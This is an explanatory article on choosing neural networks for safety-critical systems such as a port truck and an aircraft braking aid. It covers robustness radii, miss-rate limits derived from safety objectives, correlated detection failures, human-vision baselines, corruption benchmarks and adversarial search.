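# Using robustness analysis to choose neural networks for safety-critical software

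## Accuracy, robustness and the choice of a network

A deep neural network is a learned function of many layers that maps an input, such as an image, to an output, such as a class label. Engineers train the network instead of writing its rules. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters, which can number hundreds of millions in a large network, until its outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. Designers use such networks where hand-written rules work badly, for instance to find people in camera images. Some of these uses are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can injure someone.

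A designer can usually choose among several networks for the same task. Changing the architecture, training set or random starting point produces a different network, and public collections offer many more. For example, an automated truck in a port must stop for people, and two candidate networks can detect people in its camera images. On a test set of clear daylight pictures, network A is right 99% of the time and network B 98%. The designer would choose A on test accuracy alone, but the truck will also drive in fog, with spray on the lens and with low sun behind the cranes, and the test doesn't measure accuracy in those conditions.

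Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review for the car industry, that source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing, two standard checks on safety-critical software, do not carry over to neural networks. The designer therefore has to judge the candidates largely by how they behave, including when the input gets worse.

### Perturbations, distances and the robustness radius

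A perturbation is a change to an input, natural or deliberate, that should not change the correct output. Haze over the port and a scratch on the lens are both perturbations. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the network gets it wrong but a person would not.

To say how large a perturbation is, one needs a distance between images. A common choice is the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel:

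‖x − x′‖∞ = max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, taken over all pixels i.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The original is (0.50, 0.20) and the altered version is (0.53, 0.18). The pixels differ by 0.03 and 0.02, and the L-infinity distance is the larger of these, 0.03. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a given distance of a given input. The ball of radius 0.03 around the original is a square when plotted, containing every image whose first pixel is between 0.47 and 0.53 and whose second is between 0.17 and 0.23.

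The robustness radius is the largest distance from a given input within which the network's decision does not change. For example, a toy network might answer "dark" when two brightness values add up to less than 0.8 and "bright" otherwise. For the original image the sum is 0.70. The smallest shift that flips the answer is to brighten both pixels by 0.05, which raises the sum to 0.80, so the robustness radius at this image is 0.05. For a real network with a million input values, nobody can work out the radius by hand like this, and finding or bounding it takes considerable computation.

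The radius has two limitations. First, it concerns only whether the decision changes, so a wrong decision can have a large radius. A network that outputs "no person" for every image has an unlimited radius everywhere and is useless. Second, a small L-infinity ball describes weather poorly. Fog that lightens every pixel by 0.2 falls far outside a ball of radius 0.03, yet a driver may still see a person standing in it.

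### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network gets right. Robustness is how well its performance holds up under change, but the term means little until two things are specified. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness assessment under the European Union's AI Act, calls them "robustness of what" (the output or performance that has to stay stable) and "robustness to what" (the changes it has to withstand). *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) adds an acceptance criterion, which separates a sufficient result from an insufficient one. "Network B is robust" specifies none of these, so it cannot be checked until it is replaced by a claim such as "Network B still detects at least 95% of people within 40 metres when fog cuts visibility to 100 metres".

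A highly accurate network is not necessarily robust. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) and *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) make this point and propose choosing networks by measured robustness.

Reliability is a separate property, the probability that a component does its job without failure over a period of use in a specified environment. For equipment that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's protection system, the usual measure is the probability of failure per demand. Both measures depend on how people use the component. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) takes from older work on software reliability the point that the same software can be much more reliable under one pattern of use than under another.

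The port truck example shows the difference. Suppose network A misjudges 1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones, while network B misjudges 2% of clear images and 5% of foggy ones. These error rates are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real ones.

| | Errors in clear images | Errors in fog | Errors per 1,000 images, 2% of them foggy | Errors per 1,000 images, 30% of them foggy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
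| Network A | 1% | 20% | 14 | 67 |
| Network B | 2% | 5% | 21 | 29 |

Network B is more robust to fog in both ports. But network A is more reliable in the port where fog is rare, and B becomes more reliable when more than about 6% of images are foggy. A designer therefore needs to know how often each condition occurs to infer reliability from robustness.

That knowledge starts with the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as the type of road or yard, the speed, the light and the amount of rain. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) argues that failures under perturbed or abnormal inputs stem from an inadequate definition of this domain and of the inputs to expect within it. The paper compares this with conventional airborne software, where engineers treat a lack of robustness as a fault in the requirements.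 The argument is persuasive for fog, which a designer can foresee and specify, but less so for adversarial examples, because an attacker looks for inputs the designer did not think of.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, and it is a property of the truck and its surroundings as a whole. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who considers equating reliability with safety one of the most stubborn misconceptions in her field. The truck can hit someone even when each part does what its specification requires. For example, the network may report a person correctly in every frame while the braking software discards any report that lasts less than half a second. Safety also doesn't require every component to be perfectly reliable. If a laser scanner also stops the truck, the network can miss a person without anyone getting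 hurt. Choosing the more robust network can therefore reduce a risk, but it cannot by itself make the truck safe.

### Where the choice falls in development

Safety-by-design means considering hazards and their mitigation from the concept and design phases on, not only at final testing. In *Safety-by-Design for Deep Learning Methods at the Example of Autonomous Driving*, Kees, Köster and Hallerbach observe that engineers often concentrate on what their stakeholders have asked for and give safety less priority. In their example, a network that estimates distances can place a vehicle too near, which may cause needless braking, or too far away, which may cause a collision. An ordinary error score may treat the two mistakes alike, so designers need a hazard analysis before they rank networks to know which errors to count.

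The team therefore chooses a network after identifying the hazards and turning them into requirements. For camera-based systems, these requirements can start from the ways the view degrades, as in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025). The choice also comes after training, because a robustness evaluation requires finished networks whose performance under standard conditions is known.

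Robustness analysis should come before integration. Engineers tune other parts of the system to the particular network, including the confidence threshold at which the truck brakes, the software that tracks a person from frame to frame, and the rules for combining camera and radar data. Swapping the network later means redoing that work, and a team under time pressure will be tempted to keep a weak network.

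A team has to revisit its choice of network after retraining, because retraining changes the parameters and so produces a new candidate. Owotogbe and colleagues ask for a new assessment after retraining and other model updates, after changes in deployment, and when someone reports a new method of attack. Companies seem to find this hard. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers who work on perception systems for vehicles. They found that software updates outpaced re-certification, and that written requirements drifted away from what the trained system did. These 16 interviews centred on the Swedish car industry and may not represent the whole field, but the same problem can arise in any team that retrains faster than it tests.

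Some teams retrain their models very often. *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 practitioners. One refreshed a recommendation system every week, and another retrained a detector of forged documents whenever 50 new good-quality forgeries had come in. Neither system was likely to injure anyone. A safety-critical team that wanted to retrain this often would need to be able to repeat its whole comparison just as often.

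### How engineers choose in practice

The best-known account of how engineers pick a ready-made network is already history. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 practitioners who used Hugging Face, the largest public registry of trained networks. Their answers fitted a process of four stages:

1. Reusability assessment. The engineer defines the task (inputs, outputs, speed, size, licence) and decides whether to reuse a network at all or to build one.
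2. Model selection. The engineer picks an architecture, then a particular trained network, guided by such things as its popularity and its training data.
3. Downstream evaluation. The engineer downloads one or a few networks, adapts them to the task, tests them and compares them.
4. Deployment. The network goes into its working environment, and trouble at this point may send the engineer back to choose another.

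Robustness comes up in this account mainly at the fourth stage, where all the participants said that characteristics such as size, robustness and documentation strongly affected moving a network to a new environment. That is late in the process to consider robustness for a port truck. The interviewees also named three main problems: missing information (ten of the 12), differences between claimed and actual performance (nine), and security and privacy risks (three). Robustness was part of the missing information, because the people who publish networks do not always measure it and the registries offered no automatic way to do so. The sample was small, and 11 of the 12 worked with language models, so the counts are not reliable estimates for engineers in general.

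Later work confirms the first two complaints on a larger scale. Almost all of the 12 practitioners valued popularity, which several took as a sign of quality or of the community's trust. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on the 500 most downloaded sentiment-analysis networks. The rank correlation between downloads and measured performance never exceeded 0.27, where 1 means identical rankings. After the researchers trained every network further on the test task, the correlation became slightly negative for some groups of texts. About 88% of the networks' authors had overstated their networks' performance.

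Popularity is partly associated with documentation. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular networks among 66,909 on Hugging Face, which by February 2026 held more than 2.6 million. The median description was 451 words for much-downloaded networks and 234 for the unpopular group, so a designer who sorts by downloads is to some extent sorting by length of description. Popularity had a negligible association with whether a network's authors had entered performance results in the structured data. Results given only in the running text did not count, so this measure understates how many authors report some.

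Engineers do care about robustness. When Wang and colleagues asked their 15 interviewees to rate nine qualities of a model, 12 gave robustness one of the two highest marks, compared with all 15 for correctness and 11 for efficiency. Most worked in fields such as finance and online commerce, where speed and cost often set the hard limits and engineers gave up some accuracy to stay within them. In a safety-critical system, the hard limits should include the safety requirements, so these ratings are a doubtful guide to priorities there.

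In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) asked 30 practitioners to name their five main difficulties with machine learning in production. Nineteen named silent failure, where a model gives a wrong output with no error message, 17 named data unlike the training data, and only nine named adversarial attacks. Nineteen relied on user feedback to notice that a model was going wrong, more than relied on any other source. That is tolerable for a shopping application, but for the truck, the first feedback could be a report of an accident. When a model started to deviate, 21 would retrain it and 10 would replace it, and either way the designer would have to choose among candidates again. The survey used a convenience sample, with health, education and finance among the most common fields, so it probably reflects ordinary practice better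 than it reflects safety engineering.

Researchers have tried to make the choice more systematic. Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues (2026), in *HugSelect*, argue that picking a model should be an explicit decision that others can audit, like the choice of any other software component. Their tool ranks 71,274 models by a weighted sum of criteria and displays how much each criterion contributed to the score. However, its evidence on quality comes from online discussions, and favourable comments from users cannot replace testing a model in fog. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives assessors a scheme for scoring how many models a team considered and whether it justified its final choice. The scheme's examples of trade-offs cover training and inference time, accuracy, fairness and interpretability but not robustness, so a team could presumably score well without having measured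 robustness.

### The order of work

The designer of a safety-critical system needs to follow a stricter sequence. The first step is to set a requirement that specifies which perturbations the system must handle, how strong they can be, and how much loss of performance is acceptable. Setting it before anyone sees results keeps the team from moving the threshold to suit a network they prefer. The designer then measures each candidate against that requirement and compares the candidates on the same images, with the same effort spent on searching for adversarial examples.

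A difference between two networks may still be due to chance in the test images or a single lucky training run, so the team should check the comparison before deciding. After the decision, the designer retests the chosen network inside the system, where its outputs steer the truck and so affect the camera's next images. From the first day, the team should keep a record of the requirement, the results, the rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them. The team repeats the process from the measurements after retraining, and from the requirement if the truck moves to a foggier port.

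## Working out how much robustness the system needs

A robustness requirement should follow from a hazard. If a designer picks a round figure, such as 95% detection in fog, an assessor cannot judge whether it is strict enough. Aviation engineers start from a safety objective, an upper limit on how often a hazardous failure may occur, and divide it among the components that could cause the failure. Until now they have done this only for hardware, because they judge software by the rigour of its development. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai extends the calculation to a neural network.

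### From a safety objective to a limit on missed images

Pai's example is a braking aid for aircraft on the ground. A camera films the way ahead, and a network searches each image for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas of the airport. When the aid confirms a sign, it warns the crew. The pilot remains the main protection, and the aid is a backup in case the pilot is distracted.

For that reason, the safety assessment rates a malfunction of the warning as minor, and aviation guidance allows a minor failure at most once in 1,000 flight hours on average. A fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to combinations of component failures, limits missed signs to 4 in 10,000 flights. The assessment assumes four-hour flights with two signs each, so it halves this figure and allows the aid to miss a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

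The aid combines the network's results from 12 images, so the network does not have to find the sign in every one. The number of images depends on how fast the aircraft can stop. The aid has to work from at most 85 metres away, at taxiing speeds of up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second). The pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by up to 6 metres per second every second. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the reaction and 20 metres while braking, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for collecting images. The aid confirms a sign when the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order, so it misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more.

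Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the misses are independent of each other, the binomial formula gives the probability that the aid misses the sign:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7, 8, …, 12.

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are missed. For p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 0.47 in 10,000, and the remaining terms bring the total to 0.50 in 10,000. The total reaches the objective of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the maximum true miss rate at 0.124 and requires a rate of no more than 0.1 in testing. A network that misses one image in ten is therefore good enough for an aid that may miss only one sign in 5,000, provided that the misses are independent.

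The limit depends on the confirmation rule as much as on the objective. By the same formula, requiring seven detections lowers the permissible p to about 0.08, and requiring five raises it to about 0.17. Requiring fewer detections lets the designer accept a weaker network, but it also means that fewer false detections are enough to set off an alarm. Pai leaves false alarms to future work and acknowledges that ignoring them makes the limits too optimistic. The limit also depends on the formula. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) assessed the original design of the braking aid using the Poisson distribution and accepted a miss rate of 0.19 with five detections required. For that combination, the binomial formula gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the objective.

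A test can only estimate the miss rate, so the team also needs to know how many images to test. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average over independent samples is likely to stray from its true value:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and the true rate, and δ is the accepted probability of a larger gap. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 1 in 1,000. The formula then gives 26,393 images. If a network scores exactly 0.1 on them, its true rate is very probably no higher than 0.112, and at that rate the aid would miss about 1 sign in 10,000. Because the inequality holds for any distribution, it requires more images than a sharper method of computing confidence bounds from test counts would. The samples must also be independent. Twelve frames from one approach to one sign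 are not, so a team that relies on the formula needs close to 26,393 separate approaches.

### When misses come together

Twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds show almost the same scene. If fog hides the sign in the first image, it will probably hide it in the twelfth. Pai concedes that the images are not independent, but argues that the formula only sets the requirement and that the team must still verify the finished system on real, correlated sequences. This defence works if the team tests whole sequences against the objective of 2 in 10,000. A team that checks only the limit of 0.1 on single images may approve a network that fails to meet the objective.

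Pai also describes the limits as a tolerable worst case, because random misses lie between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. This argument is weaker, because clustered misses do more harm than random ones at the same average rate. Random misses are therefore not the worst case the designer has to expect.

In the extreme case, misses are fully correlated, so the network detects the sign in all 12 images or in none. Twelve images then give no more protection than one, and the probability of missing the sign is p. At p = 0.1, the network would miss 1,000 signs in 10,000 operations, which is 500 times the objective.

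A less extreme case is harder to notice. Suppose that misses are independent at p = 0.1, except in a few operations where mud on the lens hides the sign throughout. The independent misses use up 0.5 of the permitted 2 in 10,000, so mud can hide the sign in at most about 1.5 of 10,000 operations. Among 26,393 test images from separate operations, about four would show a sign hidden by mud, too few to visibly change the average. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) treats correlation between observations as the main technical difficulty in bounding failed detections, and sets aside a separate share of the permitted risk for contexts in which the robot cannot detect things safely. The designer of the braking aid could set aside a share for mud in the same way.

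Work on road vehicles suggests that a detector's misses usually persist from one time step to the next. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) describe a laser-based detector that lost a car for three time steps, probably because the car was distant and black surfaces absorb laser light, and then found it again. Tracking software that assumed independent misses at a rate of 5% would have calculated an 11% probability that the car still existed. Assuming that misses persist raised the probability to 87.5%. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that, in simulated driving, detecting the vehicle ahead more than about 75% of the time did not further reduce collisions, and that the length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

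Some systems fail only after an unbroken run of misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which the tracking software forgets a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and each had a probability of 10%, the chance of fourteen in a row would be one in 100 trillion. Almost every crash of this kind would therefore have a persistent cause, and the designer could learn almost nothing about the risk from the average miss rate.

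### Two networks in fog

The following example is hypothetical, but it uses the braking aid's real confirmation rule and objective. Fog occurs in 2% of taxi operations. Network A misses the sign in 8% of clear images and 30% of foggy ones, while network B misses it in 9.5% of clear images and 15% of foggy ones. Fog raises the miss rate for all 12 images, but misses are assumed to be independent within each condition.

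| | Misses per image: clear | Misses per image: fog | Misses per image: average | Missed signs per 10,000 clear operations | Missed signs per 10,000 foggy operations | Missed signs per 10,000 operations overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 8% | 30% | 8.4% | 0.12 | 386 | 7.8 |
| Network B | 9.5% | 15% | 9.6% | 0.36 | 6.7 | 0.5 |

Both networks miss fewer than 10% of images on average, so both meet the limit for single images, and A has the better average. But with A, the aid misses 7.8 signs in 10,000 operations, almost four times the objective, compared with only 0.5 with B. Nearly all of the failures with A happen in fog. The aid fails only when the network gets at least seven images wrong, so the probability of failure rises steeply with the miss rate. Raising the miss rate from 15% to 30% makes the aid 57 times as likely to miss a sign.

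The designer can also work backwards to find how well A must perform in fog. Clear weather accounts for 0.11 of the 2 misses permitted per 10,000 operations (98% of 0.12), which leaves 1.89 for fog. Fog covers 2% of operations, so A may miss the sign in at most 1.89 / 0.02, or about 94, of 10,000 foggy operations. By the binomial formula, that is a miss rate of about 0.23 per foggy image. A's current rate is 0.30, so it has to improve, while B has some margin at 0.15.

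This limit is uncertain, partly because it depends on how often the airport has fog. If fog occurred in 5% of operations, A's limit would fall to about 0.20, but if it occurred in fewer than about 0.5%, A would meet the objective as it is.

The permissible miss rate depends even more on whether misses in successive foggy images are independent. If a network detected the sign either in all 12 foggy images or in none, network B would miss it in 15% of foggy operations. That is 30 in 10,000 operations overall, fifteen times the objective. To pass under this assumption, either network would need a miss rate in fog of less than 1%. The permissible rate could therefore be anywhere between 1% and 23%, and only tests on whole foggy sequences can narrow that range.

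The third uncertainty is whether the objective is strict enough for fog. The assessment rated the failure as minor because the pilot also looks for the sign, but fog hides the sign from the pilot too. An average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 permits a rate of 94 in 10,000 during fog, when the crew needs the aid most. An assessor could reasonably demand a separate, stricter objective for fog.

Pai suggests dividing the tolerable error of 0.124 into a part for perturbed inputs and a part for ordinary ones, but does not derive a requirement for robustness. Dividing the average is not enough, because each condition needs its own limit. In the example, fog contributes only 0.006 to network A's average miss rate of 0.084, so A would pass unless the part reserved for perturbed inputs were tiny.

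In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) build such limits into a template for the safety case of an automated vehicle. They count only hazardous misses, which are those that can lead to harm, such as failing to detect a vehicle within 20 metres. They multiply the rate of these misses in each condition by how often the condition occurs, and add up the results. They also ask the team to decide for each condition whether misses in a sequence of frames are independent. In their example, errors caused by rain or snow may be independent from frame to frame, but errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car are not, because the same surface remains in view. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) similarly derives a permissible miss rate for motorway driving from a target failure rate for the whole vehicle and the probability that a miss in traffic leads to a failure.

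### Listing the perturbations

Before setting limits, the designer needs a list of the perturbations to consider, such as fog. The list should come from the operational design domain, but a description such as "port roads, day and night, all weather" is too coarse to serve as one. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), engineers at the supplier Bosch, argue that nobody can specify an open environment down to the level of pixels. They recommend using the description to plan where and when to collect data, and relying on real recordings for the details that nobody specified. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes processes for specifying two domains, one for operating the system and one for its learned component. The distinction is also useful for the port truck,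 since a wet camera lens affects the network's input but hardly appears in a description of the roads.

Checklists help to find what the team would otherwise forget. CV-HAZOP is a catalogue of 1,470 ways in which something can disturb computer vision. It goes through the light source, the medium that the light crosses, the object, the observer (usually a camera) and the algorithm, and applies guide words to the properties of each. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, removed the entries that a change to a single image cannot represent and kept 954. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) also sorts degradations by cause and includes faults in image processing and transmission. For the port truck, a list along these lines might begin as follows:

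| Where the disturbance arises | Perturbation | Measure of strength | Source for its frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Low sun behind the cranes | Height of the sun above the horizon | Almanac and route plans |
| Medium | Fog | Visibility in metres | Weather records |
| Object | Dark, wet clothing | Share of light reflected | Survey of the site |
| Camera | Spray on the lens | Share of the lens covered | Cleaning and inspection logs |
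| Transmission | Heavy image compression | Compression rate | System logs |

The boundary of the operational design domain determines how strong each perturbation can get. If the port stops its trucks when visibility drops below 100 metres, the requirement has to cover visibility somewhat below 100 metres too, because fog is patchy and the visibility sensor can be wrong. Stating the limit in physical units is important. Many test sets grade their corruptions in numbered levels, but *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* found that nominal severity relates inconsistently to how much an image is distorted, so an assessor can't tell from "fog, level 3" which weather the network can cope with.

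Salay and colleagues suggest taking the frequencies of rain, visibility and sunlight from weather bureaus, and those of vehicle colours and shapes from sales statistics. They warn that these figures vary with geography and that conditions are not always independent of the hazard. For instance, rain reduces visibility and makes the road slippery, so the truck detects people later and needs more room to stop. A designer who used the yearly average for rain would underestimate how often these two problems coincide.

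Perturbations can also combine. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports cases in which several extreme conditions together kept detection unreliable as the vehicle approached the object. No team can test every combination, since five perturbations at four strengths each produce 1,024. A team can start with combinations of perturbations that share a cause, such as rain and spray on the lens, and with combinations that occur where stopping is hardest.

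Any list of perturbations will be incomplete. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which were not on the roads when many data sets were collected, and sensors that change as they age. They also point out that rare events with severe consequences can matter as much as frequent, milder ones, so the team should not remove a perturbation from the list only because it is rare.

### Limits based on what people can still recognise

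Weather records can show how thick the fog gets but not whether it is reasonable to expect a camera to see through it. Hu and colleagues use human sight as the reference. If a change to an image does not affect what people recognise, it should not affect the network either. They express this in two requirements:

- Correctness-preservation: the network's accuracy on changed images must be at least as high as on the originals, for all changes that leave human accuracy unaffected.
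- Prediction-preservation: the network's answers must stay as consistent under these changes as they are under minimal ones, up to the point where people's own answers begin to shift. Checking this requires no correct labels, so a team can use unlabelled recordings.

Both need a measure of change that corresponds to what people see. The researchers define visual change as 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) is a published score that equals 1 for an undamaged image and falls towards 0 as visual information is lost. Changes that people cannot see, or that improve the image, count as 0. The settings of an image filter would be an unsuitable measure because the same increase in brightness can wash out a bright picture and improve a dark one.

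They then measured where human performance begins to drop. About 2,000 people on a crowdsourcing platform saw images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they contained a car. For each of eight kinds of change, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and changed images and had five people judge each image. They sorted the results by visual change and used a statistical test to find the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. Some of the resulting limits were:

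| Change to the image | Limit for correct answers | Limit for consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People coped with severe blur and noise but much less well with shifted colours, so a single limit for all perturbations would have been too strict for some and too lax for others. The limits also depend on the images. On a second data set with very low resolution, the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61. A port operator would therefore have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own cameras, but 5,000 judgements of 0.2 seconds each take only about 17 minutes of viewing.

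None of the 13 networks that the researchers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test was very strict. A network passed only if the researchers could be 95% confident that its accuracy did not drop at all, and a network whose accuracy was truly unaffected would pass only about one time in 20. The best network under Gaussian noise lost about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A usable requirement should permit a small, stated loss, which engineers can derive from the safety objective.

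The human limits are open to other objections:

- The statistical test ties them to the size of the experiment. With fewer participants, only a larger drop is significant, so a cheaper study tends to credit people with more tolerance and to demand more of the network.
- A glance of 200 milliseconds makes the comparison with a network fairer, but a truck driver can look for longer and would probably recognise more.
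- Deciding whether a picture contains a car is also easier than finding a person between containers. Hu and colleagues leave other tasks to future work.
- They assumed that all settings of each filter are equally likely, and acknowledge that heavy snow, for example, matters less in the tropics.

A later and larger study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), compared networks with people over the whole range of visual change. Its 7,718 participants sorted images into 16 categories under 14 kinds of corruption. None of the networks matched human accuracy over the full range, and the gap was widest for blur. Under frost, a standard ResNet-50 network achieved 52% of human performance on an index that gives no credit for beating people. Under extreme Gaussian noise, where people's accuracy had collapsed,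 the three best of the 21 networks were more accurate than people. A designer can therefore sometimes ask for more robustness than human sight provides.

Shen and colleagues also found that people reacted in much the same way to four types of noise, and likewise to five types of blur, so a team can measure human performance on one type in each group and reuse the result for the others. The team still has to test the network on each type, because most of the networks performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, though the average person can hardly tell the two apart. The VIF measure applies only to changes in pixel values, so a team cannot use it to set limits for a camera that has been knocked out of position.

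Experiments with people can show how strong a disturbance a network should be expected to handle, and the safety objective determines how many misses are acceptable within that range. For the port truck, the fog requirement would specify visibility down to 100 metres, a person within 40 metres, and a maximum miss rate worked out from the hazard, the truck's confirmation rule and the frequency of fog. The designer would then reject any network that exceeds this miss rate, however well it performs in clear weather.

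The two sources can also conflict. In fog so thick that people can't recognise anyone 40 metres away, a requirement based on human performance wouldn't require the network to do so either, but the truck could still run someone over. A human driver would slow down or stop. The designer has to make the truck do the same, add a sensor that works in fog, or exclude such fog from the operational design domain.

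## Measuring robustness by testing and sampling

To check a network against a requirement such as the fog limit for the port truck, the designer runs the network on perturbed images and counts the errors. The meaning of that count depends on how the designer chose the perturbations. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, distinguish robustness to unintended corruption from robustness to deliberate attack. The designer can apply a corruption at graded strengths, search for the most damaging perturbation, or draw perturbations at random. A network that does well on one of these tests can fail another completely.

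### Natural corruptions at graded strengths

The best-known corruption benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They took 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and applied 15 filters to each: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, and changes to brightness, contrast, shape, resolution and compression. Each filter has five strengths, so a network classifies 75 altered versions of every photograph. The original labels still apply, so nobody has to relabel the images. One graphics processor can finish the 3.75 million classifications within a day.

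The benchmark condenses the results into a single score. For each corruption c, it adds up the network's error rates E at the five strengths and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early network that serves as the reference:

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + … + E₅) / (R₁ + R₂ + … + R₅), where R is AlexNet's error rate.

The final score is the average CE over the 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's error rate stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also removes the network's own error rates, which are needed to check a safety requirement. A score of 0.5 can mean 40% errors where AlexNet makes 80%, or 25% where AlexNet makes 50%. A designer should therefore ask for the error rates themselves.

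Averaging causes a bigger problem. Suppose that two networks look for people within 40 metres of the truck, and the requirement is to detect 95% of them when visibility is 100 metres. The figures are invented:

| Visibility | 800 m | 400 m | 200 m | 100 m | 50 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 99% | 99% | 98% | 91% | 73% | 92% |
| Network B | 97% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 48% | 87% |

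Network A has the better average but fails the requirement, which B meets. A's lead comes entirely from the test at 50 metres, where the port doesn't let its trucks drive. Without that test, the two averages are identical, even though the networks differ at 100 metres. Plotting each network's whole row as a robustness curve shows A's failure and B's steep drop somewhere below 100 metres. The team should therefore add tests at 90 and 80 metres before it trusts B.

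An average over corruptions can mislead in the same way. A network that is right 90% of the time under 14 corruptions and 50% of the time in fog averages 87%, which is higher than the average of a network that scores 86% on all 15. Averages over classes can also mislead. Fraunhofer IKS's *Results of the Robustness Evaluation*, a sample report from a testing tool, describes a network with an overall accuracy of 83% that mistook 16.8% of cats for dogs. If the classes were "person" and "container", the designer would need to see that figure separately. The tool also scores how far the network's confidence in its first choice exceeds that in its second. This score is quick to compute because it needs only the network's predictions, but it cannot replace a corruption test because the tool does not perturb any images.

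A filter also only approximates weather. The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud pattern blended into the photograph, regardless of each object's distance. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and the truck has to detect people at a distance. Filters are good enough for discarding weak candidates early, but to show that a network meets the fog requirement, the team needs recordings from real fog, or at least a simulation that takes distance into account.

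### Adversarial search

An attacker does not pick perturbations at random. To imitate one, the tester looks for the perturbation δ that maximises the network's loss L, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label y:

δ* = arg max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ.

Nobody can try every perturbation within the distance γ, so the search follows the gradient, which indicates for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step:

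δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(gradient of L)).

Here α is the step size, and "clip" returns any pixel that has changed by more than the permitted distance to that limit. The toy network from the first section classifies an image as "dark" when its two brightness values add up to less than 0.8. For the image (0.50, 0.20), brightening either pixel raises the loss. If each step brightens both pixels by 0.02 and the permitted distance is 0.06, the sum rises from 0.70 to 0.74, 0.78 and 0.82, and the third step changes the classification to "bright".

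A tester who had stopped after two steps would have found nothing, although the robustness radius at this image is only 0.05. The attack budget is the number of steps and restarts that a tester allows. Restarts matter because the loss of a real network has many local peaks, and a search can get stuck on a low one. With a budget of 20 steps and 10 restarts, testing 10,000 images takes 2 million steps, and each step requires running the network and computing a gradient. An ordinary accuracy test on the same images takes 10,000 runs.

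A successful search proves that an adversarial example exists. Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that if the search fails, the tester learns nothing about whether one exists. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore only an upper limit on the share that are robust, and a lower limit requires a proof.

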